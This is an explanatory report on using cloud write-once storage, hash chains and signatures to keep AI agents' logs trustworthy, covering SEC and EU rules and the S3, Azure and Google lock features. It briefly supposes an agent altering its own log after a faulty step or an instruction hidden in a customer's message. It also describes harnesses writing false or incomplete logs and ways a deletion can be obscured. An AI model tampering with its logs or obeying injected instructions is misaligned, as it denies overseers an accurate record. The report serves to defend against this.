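# Write-once storage and cloud log-integrity features for AI agent logs

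## What makes an agent's log usable as evidence?

Large cloud services, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, offer write-once storage and log-integrity checks to protect stored records against later change. Write-once storage prevents a record from being overwritten or erased until a set time has passed, a practice that grew out of rules for brokers' records. An integrity check keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of a file so that a later reader can tell whether the file has changed. These features aren't specific to AI, but they matter for AI agents because companies now let agents handle money, files and correspondence, and an agent's log is often the main account of what it did.

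An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. The software around the model, called the agent harness, gives the model its instructions, calls the outside tools the model requests, and usually writes the log. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes and is responsible for what the agent does.

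Refunds are a typical job for such a system. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a phone agent that looks up a caller's order and processes a refund. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers three additions to AWS's customer-service agents on 30 November 2026.

Suppose a retailer's agent runs on AWS and refunds a customer $4,800 at 14:47. To issue the refund, the agent calls a function, a small program that AWS runs on request through its Lambda service. The function contacts a payment firm, which moves the money. A week later, the retailer's accountants dispute the refund because they can't find a reason for the amount or anyone who remembers approving it.

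### What the log has to contain

To be useful to the accountants, the log must contain the prompts (the retailer's standing instructions and the customer's messages), the tool calls and their results, and any approval a person gave. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds database queries, file operations and handoffs between agents. It also distinguishes actions that merely appear in a log from those a reader can reconstruct. An entry for a call to the refund function at 14:47 is nearly useless without the amount and order number, because a reader can't reconstruct the refund from it.

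If a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 1,000 dollars. Without a field for approvals, even thousands of log entries can't establish whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove this in a short proposition, which they call "not a deep result". Published lists of recommended fields do have such gaps. AWS's guidance for agent builders, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, lists seven fields: time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, rationale and outcome. It doesn't list the arguments of a call, so the retailer would have to add its own field to record the 4,800 dollars. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found the same omission in a draft on agent identity from the IETF, which writes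 many of the internet's technical standards.

After the accountants, an investigator may read the log to find out whether somebody broke in, or a court may use it to settle a customer's claim that the money never arrived. Payment companies already plan for such disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google protocol whose records can show what information each participant received. Regulators are another audience, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Zhao notes that this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III.

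Readers who did not watch an agent work often cannot tell whether its log has been altered, even when they read it carefully. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 115 records of agent runs, changed one thing in a copy of each, and asked language models and people which records looked altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean records. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean records. The human panel did worst, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean records. The researchers had screened the alterations for subtlety, so clumsier edits would presumably be caught more often, but a court could hardly base a finding on the judgment of a reader who misses half of the careful ones.

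### Three layers of record

The harness log is the fullest record of the refund. It contains the customer's complaint, the model's replies, the call to the refund function and the amount. Its weakness is that the software that carried out the refund also wrote the log, and the retailer controls that software. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found no independently written log in any of them. Thirteen kept no record of the kind an outsider would need for a check. The other three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, but the framework itself wrote that log.

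A second record may come from the agent platform, the product or service in which the agent runs. According to the AWS guidance, AWS's platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, automatically captures reasoning chains and tool calls for agents on its runtime.

The cloud provider's log of calls to its own services, which on AWS is CloudTrail, lies beneath both. CloudTrail sorts most of its entries into two kinds. Management events record changes to how resources are set up, such as creating a storage bucket, changing a permission or replacing a function's code. Data events record the use of those resources, such as reading a file or running a function. CloudTrail logs management events by default and, according to AWS's Lambda documentation, shows the past 90 days of them in a history that users cannot alter. Data events are off unless the account holder switches them on, and AWS warns of additional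 charges for them in *Logging data events*.

This division is a problem for the retailer. If somebody replaced the refund function's code the day before, CloudTrail recorded the change. But the function's run at 14:47 is a data event, and AWS's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?* confirms that CloudTrail does not log such calls by default. Turning on data-event logging after the dispute begins will not create the missing entry. The agent platform's own activity also consists mostly of data events. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists operations on AgentCore's runtime, gateway, browser and payments among them.

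Even with the setting on, the entry contains little detail. AWS published a complete sample when it introduced logging of function calls in 2017. The sample includes the user who made the call, the time to the second, the network address, the function's name and version, and an identifier for the request. The response field is empty, and the data the caller passed to the function is not included. For the refund, then, CloudTrail would show that the agent's account ran the refund function at 14:47. It would not show the amount, the customer, or the function's message to the payment firm, which is not an AWS service.

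If a harness saves the request identifier with its own log entry, a reader can at least match that entry to the corresponding CloudTrail event. Without the identifier, the reader has to match them by timestamp, and CloudTrail's log files do not list events in order.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns any input, whether one digit or a year of logs, into 64 characters. The result begins with 6b86b273 for the text "1" and with d4735e3a for the text "2". Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file that still matches its old hash is almost certainly unchanged.

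In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before. In a toy version that can be computed by hand, the hash of a refund is the last two digits of seven times the previous hash plus the amount, and the starting hash is zero.

| Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 20 |
| 4,800 dollars | 7 × 20 + 4,800 = 4,940 | 40 |
| 35 dollars | 7 × 40 + 35 = 315 | 15 |

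Suppose somebody changes 4,800 to 480. The second line now gives 620, so its hash should be 20, and the stored 40 exposes the edit. Correcting the 40 to 20 only moves the trouble down a line, where the hash should now be 75 instead of 15. (An edit from 4,800 to 4,900 would slip through, because two digits make far too short a fingerprint. SHA-256 closes that gap.)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, applies the same idea to an agent's decisions. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and a SHA-256 hash computed from those two values and the row's contents. A checking program recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first break in the chain. *aiAuthZ* notes that someone with enough privilege to rewrite the entire table can recompute every hash, so the altered log will pass this check. Only an external anchor, a copy of the latest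 hash held by a party that does not control the log, exposes such a rewrite. In the toy log, the anchor would be an outsider's written copy of "15".

A digital signature links a file's fingerprint to the signer. The signer computes a value from the file with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed file, but the key's owner can. If the retailer signs its own logs, it can therefore change a log and sign the new version.

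A log is tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter, and tamper-evident if alterations can be detected afterwards. A storage lock mainly provides tamper resistance, while hashes and signatures mainly provide tamper evidence. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. For example, the AWS guidance recommends a storage lock as a way to get "tamper-evident audit trails". Nian and colleagues mix both properties in a single four-step scale, which runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. A signed file on an ordinary disk gets the highest grade, even though anyone with access to the disk can erase both the file and its signature.

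### Unaltered is not the same as complete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness or the platform wrote them, and it is complete if it records everything that happened. Hash chains and signatures provide only integrity. If the harness had never recorded the 4,800-dollar refund, the toy log would contain refunds of 120 and 35 dollars with hashes 20 and 75, and every check would pass.

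Dai and colleagues tested this on a real harness, the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider write a false log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as designed, because no entry changed after aider wrote it.

Gaps also occur by accident. The same researchers ran another coding harness, SWE-agent, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. For instance, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by the security-training company Pistachio, reports that in July 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot could also summarise a file for a user without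 leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault that August and told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose it to customers. The OECD's international incident database lists the case as *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). A few weeks later, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not logging some administrative actions, including changes to how agents share and authenticate.

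A second record by a different writer exposes gaps in an agent's log. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The mismatch would give the company's accountants a reason to ask about the fourth email, but it can't show who sent it. The agent may have acted outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

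Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons by keeping a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model. On one set of runs, with every rule fixed in advance, checking against the ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Those runs were short coding tasks in a sandbox, and a retailer's systems are messier, but the result is still the best reason to pay for data events. CloudTrail's entry for 14:47 doesn't include the refund amount, but the retailer's software did not write that entry, so if the harness log shows no refund at that minute, something is missing. The payment firm's books are better evidence because they include the amount and neither the retailer nor AWS keeps them.

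### Who might want the record changed

An intruder who tricked the agent into paying would want the 14:47 entry to disappear. So might an employee who set the refund limit too high or shared in the money. In December 2020, for example, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company, used his administrative access to copy gigabytes of confidential data and altered the company's log retention policies to hide it. He also renamed session files to cast suspicion on colleagues. According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he then joined the team that was cleaning up after the breach.

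The agent itself could also alter entries if it has permission to change its own log, either through a faulty step or because someone hid an instruction in a customer's message.

The deployer, here a retailer facing a lawsuit over the refund, also has an interest in what the log contains and usually has the widest access to it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agent records outside the company, lists altering or deleting logs after an incident among the threats to plan for. It adds that if the operator controls an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

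The agent platform's operator and the cloud provider also have interests in what the log shows, though people discuss these less. If a fault in the platform turned 480 dollars into 4,800, its operator might prefer the record to show the model or the retailer at fault. The cloud provider runs the refund function, the storage and CloudTrail, and it might want to hide its own failure or break-in. What each of these parties could do to the log depends on its permissions. If the retailer runs its agent on AgentCore, AWS is both platform operator and cloud provider, so it writes two of the three layers of record.

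## What does "write once" mean in law, and must agent logs meet it?

Employees, intruders and the firm itself may all want to change a stockbroker's records, and the same is true of an agent's log. For decades, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated how brokers keep their records. Paragraph (f) of its Rule 17a-4, which covers electronic records, gave "write once, read many" (WORM) a legal meaning. Most companies that run agents aren't brokers, so the rule doesn't apply to them. But vendors describe their locks in the rule's terms, so deployers need to know what those terms cover.

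### From optical disks to control codes

Brokers once kept their records on paper or microfilm. In 1993 the SEC proposed letting them use optical disks too. A laser burned a pattern into a metal film on the disk, and nobody could undo the burn, so the disk itself protected the record. Some commenters objected to naming a single technology, so the final rule, in the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997), allowed any electronic medium that kept records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". In practice this still meant optical disks, the main digital storage medium of the time.

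In law, a write-once (WORM) record has to stay unchanged only until a set date. By 2003, vendors were offering brokers systems that kept records on ordinary magnetic disks, stored an expiry date with each record, and blocked any change or deletion until that date. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted such systems if "integrated hardware and software control codes" prevented overwriting and erasure. Once the retention period ends, a broker may delete the record and reuse the space. That period is three years for many of a broker's business communications.

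The SEC rejected systems that only reduce the risk of a change, such as those that rely on passwords or approval policies. It also rejected systems that store only a fingerprint of each record, because a fingerprint can't restore the original. WORM in the legal sense therefore means tamper resistance, and a hash chain on an ordinary disk would not qualify, however good its cryptography. Brokers had recently been deleting emails, which gave the SEC a reason to insist on this.

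The 2003 text also contains advice that applies equally well to agent logs. Senior managers should approve how the system assigns retention periods. A record that arrives without a retention period should stay locked permanently by default. The system must also be able to keep records past their expiry date, for example after a subpoena. Today's cloud services provide legal holds for this purpose. The SEC did not discuss what the maker of the control codes could do to a record.

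In 2019 the SEC went further and said that software alone could provide the lock. That interpretation suits cloud storage, where customers rent space and don't choose the disks.

### The audit-trail alternative

Brokers disliked WORM, and in 2017 a group of trade associations petitioned the SEC to drop the requirement, describing WORM systems as "costly, outmoded, and inefficient storage containers". A broker's working systems change with every trade, so firms copied their records into a separate locked store that they used for nothing else. The brokerage Fidelity told the SEC that even examiners usually request customised extracts from the working systems, because WORM records are hard to search.

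The SEC conceded the point in its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), with one exception. SEC staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected that somebody had altered a record. That exception is a good reason to keep a locked copy. The retailer's accountants would likewise start with the ordinary log of the 4,800-dollar refund and would need a locked copy only if they came to doubt that log.

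The trade associations wanted a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls, like the one that the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had adopted that year. The SEC refused because such a duty sets no specific outcome that anyone can test. Instead, it kept WORM and added an alternative, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. A broker may now use a system in which people can change records, provided that the system can still produce the original. According to the staff's guide for small firms, the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the system must keep a time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period, containing:

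- every change to the record and every deletion of all or part of it;
- when each action that created, changed or deleted the record took place;
- who did it, if the actor was an individual;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to rebuild the original.

The third item is conditional because of automation. The draft rule would have required the time of "operator entries" and the identity of an individual in every case. A compliance company, National Regulatory Services, objected that the actor is often an automated process. The SEC then deleted the reference to operators, required the individual's identity only "if applicable", and explained that the trail should cover "both human-initiated and automated actions". The trail must therefore include any change an agent makes to a broker's record and the time of the change. The rule is less clear about whether the trail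 must also identify the agent, the model it ran on and who had instructed it. It doesn't list these details, but a careful broker could record them under the last item, since a trail that attributes a change only to "automated process" would be of little help to an investigator.

Suppose a brokerage's system records a sale of 4,800 dollars, and an employee later wants to change the figure to 480. In a WORM store, the employee could only add a new record beside the old one. In an audit-trail system, the employee could change the working record to 480, but the brokerage would need to be able to produce the original 4,800, the time of the change and the employee's identity.

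The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same protection as WORM, but it does so only if an employee who can edit a record can't also edit its trail. The rule requires a trail that ensures authenticity but leaves the method to the broker. The broker doesn't have to put the trail on locked storage, hash it or give a copy to an outsider, and a database administrator may control both the record and its trail. For an agent's log, which the deployer might have reason to alter, this gives weaker protection than locked storage.

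The rule also has two limits that matter for agents. First, the audit-trail requirement applies to final records, not drafts. The SEC's example is the blotter, a broker's daily list of trades and payments. The broker's software may update the underlying data all day, but only the daily record needs a trail. Second, the rule requires a system to verify the "completeness and accuracy" of its storage processes, but this only means verifying that a record entering the system arrives whole. The check can't detect that an agent harness never sent a record.

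### What cloud providers promise the SEC

An outside company that holds a broker's records must file a written undertaking with the SEC. The requirement dates from the 1970s, when the SEC worried about record-keeping companies that refused to hand over a broker's books because of unpaid fees. In the traditional undertaking, the company agrees to let examiners inspect the records and to supply "true, correct, complete and current" paper copies.

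Commenters told the SEC that cloud providers could not promise this. Brokers often encrypt their files, so the provider may be unable to read or print them. AWS argued that its customers control who can access their content. The SEC accepted that cloud services work differently from a traditional archive, but noted that a provider can still block access to its own servers. It therefore wrote an alternative undertaking for cloud providers.

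The alternative requires the broker to have independent access, meaning that it can access and produce the records without the provider doing anything. A broker that must first ask the provider to decrypt a file doesn't qualify. The provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker. It promises to help, within its ability, when the SEC examines, downloads or transfers them, and not to "impede or prevent" this. It makes the same promise to a trustee liquidating a failed brokerage.

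The provider's undertaking covers only access to the records, so it gives an examiner some protection against a provider that withholds records but none against one that changes them. The provider does not promise that the records are unaltered, that none are missing, or that its own staff can't change them. The undertaking no longer includes the words "true, correct, complete" because the broker is now responsible for producing such copies.

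Deletion is a partial exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises most US brokers, had found contracts that let record-keeping companies delete a broker's records, typically when the broker stopped paying. The SEC replied that such clauses conflict with the rule, and that a company which deletes records early may be liable for helping the broker violate it. The risk of liability gives providers a reason not to delete records early, but it doesn't help anyone detect a deletion.

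### Cohasset assessments

Before the 2022 amendments, a broker had to file a statement that its storage met the rule's conditions. The statement could come from the broker, the storage vendor or another outside expert. The amendments ended this requirement, but vendors still use expert opinions to show that their storage is suitable for brokers. Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, usually writes these opinions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refer customers to Cohasset reports on their own storage.

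Cohasset Associates' *IBM Cloud Object Storage (COS) Compliance Assessment* (2023), which IBM commissioned, is a typical case. Cohasset compared each of the rule's requirements with the functions of IBM's storage. Its evidence consisted of conversations, system documentation, user and administrator guides, and related material from IBM or public sources. The assessment does not list tests on a running system or a review of the software's code among that evidence.

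Such an opinion is useful because a careful reader of the manuals would notice if the product lacked a legal hold or let an administrator shorten a retention period. That reader would be less likely to catch a software fault or undocumented access for the vendor's engineers. Another reason for some caution is that the vendor is Cohasset's client, although Cohasset discloses this and says its opinion is neither an endorsement nor legal advice.

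Cohasset concludes that IBM's storage has the functions the rule requires "when properly configured" and when the customer uses one of its two lock features. Cohasset did not examine any customer's settings, so a customer who leaves the lock off can show the same report but has no WORM records. If the retailer answered doubts about its refund log with a Cohasset report, the accountants should ask which lock was on at 14:47 and how long its retention period was.

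The assessment covers only the WORM option. For brokers that choose the audit trail, Cohasset suggests storing both the records and their trails on locked storage "for enhanced control". That would address the risk from the administrator who controls both, but it would also bring back the separate store that the trade associations wanted to eliminate.

### When an agent's log becomes a broker's record

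Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Another rule sets similar conditions for some dealers in security-based swaps, and FINRA requires the same format for records kept under its own rules. None of these rules applies to the retailer, so it may keep its refund agent's log in a format they would not allow.

Whether a brokerage's message counts as a record depends on its content. The SEC settled this for email in 1997. Brokers must keep electronic messages that relate to their "business as such", including messages between colleagues, and may discard the rest. They must also make and keep certain documents, such as order tickets, trade confirmations and customer ledgers.

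Suppose a customer writes to a brokerage's agent asking it to sell 40 shares at 120 dollars. The agent looks up the account, drafts a reply and discards it, places the order and emails a confirmation. The customer's message, the order and the email are all records, as they would be if an employee had handled the request. The lookup, the discarded draft and the model's reasoning are harder to classify. The 1997 text suggests keeping them, since internal messages count and an agent's call to an account database is arguably an internal message about the firm's business. But the 2022 text suggests they need not be kept, since it exempts drafts and passing updates that no other rule requires a broker to keep, and much of an agent's log resembles the blotter data that changes all day.

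*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, recommends logging an agent's intermediate tool calls, data fetches and decision pathways, and treating those logs as records under Rule 17a-4. This advice is not binding, but it is sensible for a firm that may have to explain a trade years later.

The regulators have been more cautious. FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its oversight report for 2026, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It says that a firm's monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs", and that firms may want to consider how to track their agents' actions and decisions. It does not mention hashes, locks or any format specific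 to agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert described the kinds of agent that FINRA's staff had seen at member firms, including some that execute trades. He added a disclaimer that the post created no new requirements.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In the report, FINRA warns that "limited auditability" can compound the risks of agents. The safeguards it suggests include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed the last suggestion would not let its agent sell the 40 shares. FINRA only suggests these safeguards,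 and a detailed activity log can still be editable.

PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a July 2026 panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers. The panelists said that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI, and that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The technology company Red Oak convened the panel, but the panelists' account is consistent with FINRA's repeated statements that its rules are technology-neutral.

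No US securities rule requires WORM storage for agent logs as such. If part of a log is a broker's record, the broker must protect that part, and since May 2023 it may do so with an audit trail instead of WORM storage. But a harness usually writes its log as a plain file, with no history of changes from which to rebuild the original, so the broker may find it easier to lock the file than to build a compliant audit trail.

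### European rules on logs

European investment firms face a stricter requirement under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and a supplementary regulation on how they must store their records. As Cohasset Associates quote it, the regulation requires that a supervisor can easily see any correction and what the record contained before it. Apart from such corrections, it must not be possible to manipulate or alter the record, whatever technology the firm uses. The regulation doesn't prescribe WORM. Firms keep many of these records for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks. If a European firm's agent handled the customer's sale, the record of the transaction would need this protection against tampering.

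The EU AI Act, by contrast, concentrates on whether logs exist and how long companies keep them. Three of its articles matter here, and all three apply only to high-risk AI systems. (In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, not the cloud provider.)

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record logs automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act leaves the fields open for other systems, so it does not settle whether an agent's log must contain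 the arguments of a tool call.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer. Each must keep the logs that are under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. If a deployer runs an agent on somebody else's platform, the harness log on the deployer's own storage is clearly under its control, but a record that only the platform's operator can read may not be.

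None of these articles requires a lock, a hash or a signature. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not mention logs, and a deployer is hardly an outsider to its own system. Arguably, a deployer who edits a log has failed to "keep" the log that the system generated. Even on that reading, the Act forbids the edit without requiring anything that would prevent or reveal it. A deployer that stored its logs unaltered as ordinary text files for six months would comply with the wording of Article 26(6).

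These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

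Refunds for shop purchases are not on the Annex III list. Unless the retailer also uses its agent for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, it will have no duty under these articles even after December 2027. If the agent does screen applicants, the retailer will have to keep its logs for at least six months, and those logs will contain personal data. Data protection law overrides the Act's retention period and can require a company to erase such data, so a deployer that voluntarily locks its logs has to choose the lock period carefully.

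## How do the storage locks of the large clouds work?

A deployer can lock its agent's logs in Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage, and it probably keeps its other files in one of these services. Each service stores a file as an object, which consists of the content, a name and metadata such as the upload time. Amazon and Google call the place that holds the objects a bucket, while Microsoft calls it a container and calls the objects blobs.

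The locks all follow the design the SEC accepted in 2003, in which software prevents a file from being changed or deleted before its expiry date. The services differ mostly in who can change the date and in how they handle a log file that is still growing.

### Amazon S3 Object Lock

S3 Object Lock works only in buckets with versioning enabled. When somebody uploads a file under an existing name, S3 keeps both files as versions of the same object, gives each an ID, and returns the newest one unless a reader requests another. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that each lock applies to a single version. Suppose a file is 15 days into a 30-day lock when somebody uploads a new file under the same name with a 60-day lock. The new version stays locked for 60 days, and the old one for its remaining 15.

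The lock is a retain-until date in the version's metadata. A user can set this date for one version, or give the bucket a default retention period in days or years. With a default period, S3 calculates the date by adding the period to each new version's upload time. If the retailer's bucket has a default of 365 days and the harness uploads the log of the $4,800 refund on 1 December 2026, S3 locks that version until 1 December 2027.

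An upload can also specify its own retention settings, which override the bucket's default, so a harness that requests a one-day lock gets one day. The retailer can prevent this with a bucket policy, a set of rules about which requests the bucket accepts. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, such a policy can set a minimum and a maximum retention period. The maximum is useful too, because anyone with permission to set retention can also extend it to as much as 100 years, and in the stricter of S3's two modes nobody can undo the extension.

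The two modes are governance and compliance. In governance mode, a user who wants to delete a locked version or shorten its lock needs a special permission, s3:BypassGovernanceRetention, and must explicitly ask to bypass the lock in the request. In compliance mode, no user can do either, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. Nobody can switch a version from compliance mode to governance mode.

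The explicit statement that governance mode requires is a weak safeguard because S3's web console adds it automatically for anyone with permission to bypass the lock. An administrator could therefore delete a locked log there without noticing the lock. Governance mode suits testing and companies that mainly worry about accidents or about intruders with ordinary permissions. It would probably not have stopped an administrator like Nickolas Sharp.

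AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data* warns that a company can't carry out a customer's request to erase personal data while a compliance-mode lock is in effect. It recommends testing a retention plan in governance mode, or with very short retention periods, before using it on real records.

A legal hold is a lock without an end date. Any user with the permission s3:PutObjectLegalHold can place or remove one, so a hold alone protects a log only from people who lack that permission. Holds and retention periods work independently, and a version stays locked until both have ended. If the refund led to a lawsuit of unknown length, AWS would advise adding a legal hold rather than extending the compliance period. The retailer could remove the hold after the case, but it could never shorten an extended period.

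AWS has also added variable retention, for records whose retention period should start with a later event, such as the settlement of a claim. The user places an event hold on the file and chooses a duration. S3 keeps the file locked while the hold is on, and sets the retain-until date when someone releases the hold. If the retailer chose a duration of one year for the refund log and released the hold when the dispute ended on 1 March 2027, the log would stay locked until 1 March 2028.

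### Deleting a locked file on S3

If a request to delete a locked file names only the file, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the newest version and hides the file from ordinary listings. The locked version remains stored. If the request includes the locked version's ID, S3 returns an "access denied" error.

A log may still exist even if S3 reports that it was deleted or the folder looks empty. To check, an investigator has to list all versions of the object (the web console has a switch for this) and open the original by its version ID. The same steps are needed if somebody uploaded an edited file under the old name, because S3 shows the edited file first and keeps the original as an earlier version.

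The investigator should also check the lock on the version in question. S3's HeadObject and GetObject operations return a version's mode, retain-until date and legal hold to users with permission to see them. For a bucket with many thousands of logs, S3 Inventory can regularly list the same details. AWS says these reports can take up to 48 hours to generate, so a direct query is better for a single disputed file.

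Delete markers are poor evidence of an attempted cover-up. AWS does not protect the markers, even when the version underneath is locked, so someone with the right permission can remove a marker and leave the bucket looking untouched. A marker can also have an innocent cause, such as the lifecycle rules many companies use to clear out old files automatically. These rules still place markers on locked files that they can't delete. To find out who or what placed a marker, an investigator would need CloudTrail's data events, which the retailer must have switched on beforehand.

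### Azure's immutable blobs

Azure attaches a retention interval to a container or a blob version and counts it from the blob's creation. The interval can be from one day to 146,000 days (400 years). A policy on a whole container also covers the blobs already in it. For example, a five-year policy set on a container with a year-old log protects that log for four more years.

Every new time-based policy starts unlocked so the customer can test it. While it is unlocked, anyone with permission to manage the policy can shorten or delete it. Once the policy is locked, nobody can delete it or change it except to extend it. Microsoft recommends locking a policy soon after creating it, typically within 24 hours, and says that only a locked policy satisfies the SEC's rule.

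Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an unlocked policy prevents deletion. The overview says that it blocks deletion and overwriting just as a locked policy does, but *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says that unlocked policies don't provide delete protection. For a log that may become evidence, this hardly matters, because anyone who can delete the policy can remove whatever protection it gives.

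The customer must also choose the scope of a policy. A container-level policy applies the same interval to every blob in the container, and blobs can't have their own policies. During the interval, Azure rejects attempts to delete or overwrite a blob, so an investigator finds the original under its usual name. After the interval ends, users can delete a blob but still can't overwrite it.

Version-level policies work more like S3 Object Lock. They require versioning, and each version can have its own retention interval and legal hold. Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains that overwriting a protected blob creates a new version and that the previous version keeps its policy. An investigator then has to look through the previous versions, as on S3.

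Azure limits changes to container-level policies and records them. Customers can extend a locked container policy at most five times. A retailer that locked its logs for one year and added a year with each extension would use up its extensions at a retention period of six years. Azure also keeps a policy audit log for the container for as long as the policy exists. For locked time-based policies, the log holds up to seven commands, each with the user's ID, the command type, the time and the retention interval.

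Version-level policies have neither the limit nor the audit log. In *Immutable Blobs Inside Azure Storage (WORM)*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, khgandhi (2023) explains that Microsoft left out the audit log so that policies on each blob could be changed any number of times. The missing log matters little for locked policies, which can only be extended. It matters more for unlocked policies and legal holds, because someone with the right permissions could remove either one and then delete the blob, and no policy audit log would show the removal. Azure has other logs that cover management activity and data operations, but customers are responsible for storing them long term.

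A legal hold on a container needs at least one tag, such as a case number, and the container's audit log records the tags along with the user and the time. If the retailer faced two lawsuits over its refund agent, it could use one tag for each.

### Log files that keep growing

A harness writes agent logs line by line, and of the three storage services, Azure handles this best. S3 doesn't let a harness add a line to a locked version, so the harness usually has to finish a file before uploading it. Until then, the log sits unlocked on the harness's own disk. If the harness uploads its log every hour, on the hour, anyone with access to that disk has 13 minutes to change an entry written at 14:47.

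Software can only add new blocks of data to the end of an Azure append blob. A setting called allowProtectedAppendWrites lets a harness keep adding blocks while a retention policy protects the existing ones. The harness could then send each refund entry to protected storage immediately after writing it.

For append blobs, Azure counts the retention interval from the last addition. In Microsoft's example, a container has a 90-day policy and software adds to a log for ten days, so the log stays protected until 100 days after its creation. This means a log that never stops growing can never be deleted. A retailer would do better to start a new blob each day. It also needs to choose the append setting before locking the policy, because nobody can change it afterwards.

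Protected appending prevents changes to the order and content of entries already in the file. It doesn't prevent someone with write permission from adding a false entry at the end, such as a supervisor's approval that nobody gave, though that entry would at least come after the refund in the file.

### Google Cloud's retention locks

Google offers one lock for whole buckets and another for single objects. A bucket retention policy sets a minimum age, and nobody can delete or replace an object in the bucket before it reaches that age. The policy applies to existing objects as well as new ones. In Google's example, a bucket with a one-year policy holds a month-old object and a two-year-old object. Users have to wait 11 months to delete the newer object but can delete the older one immediately.

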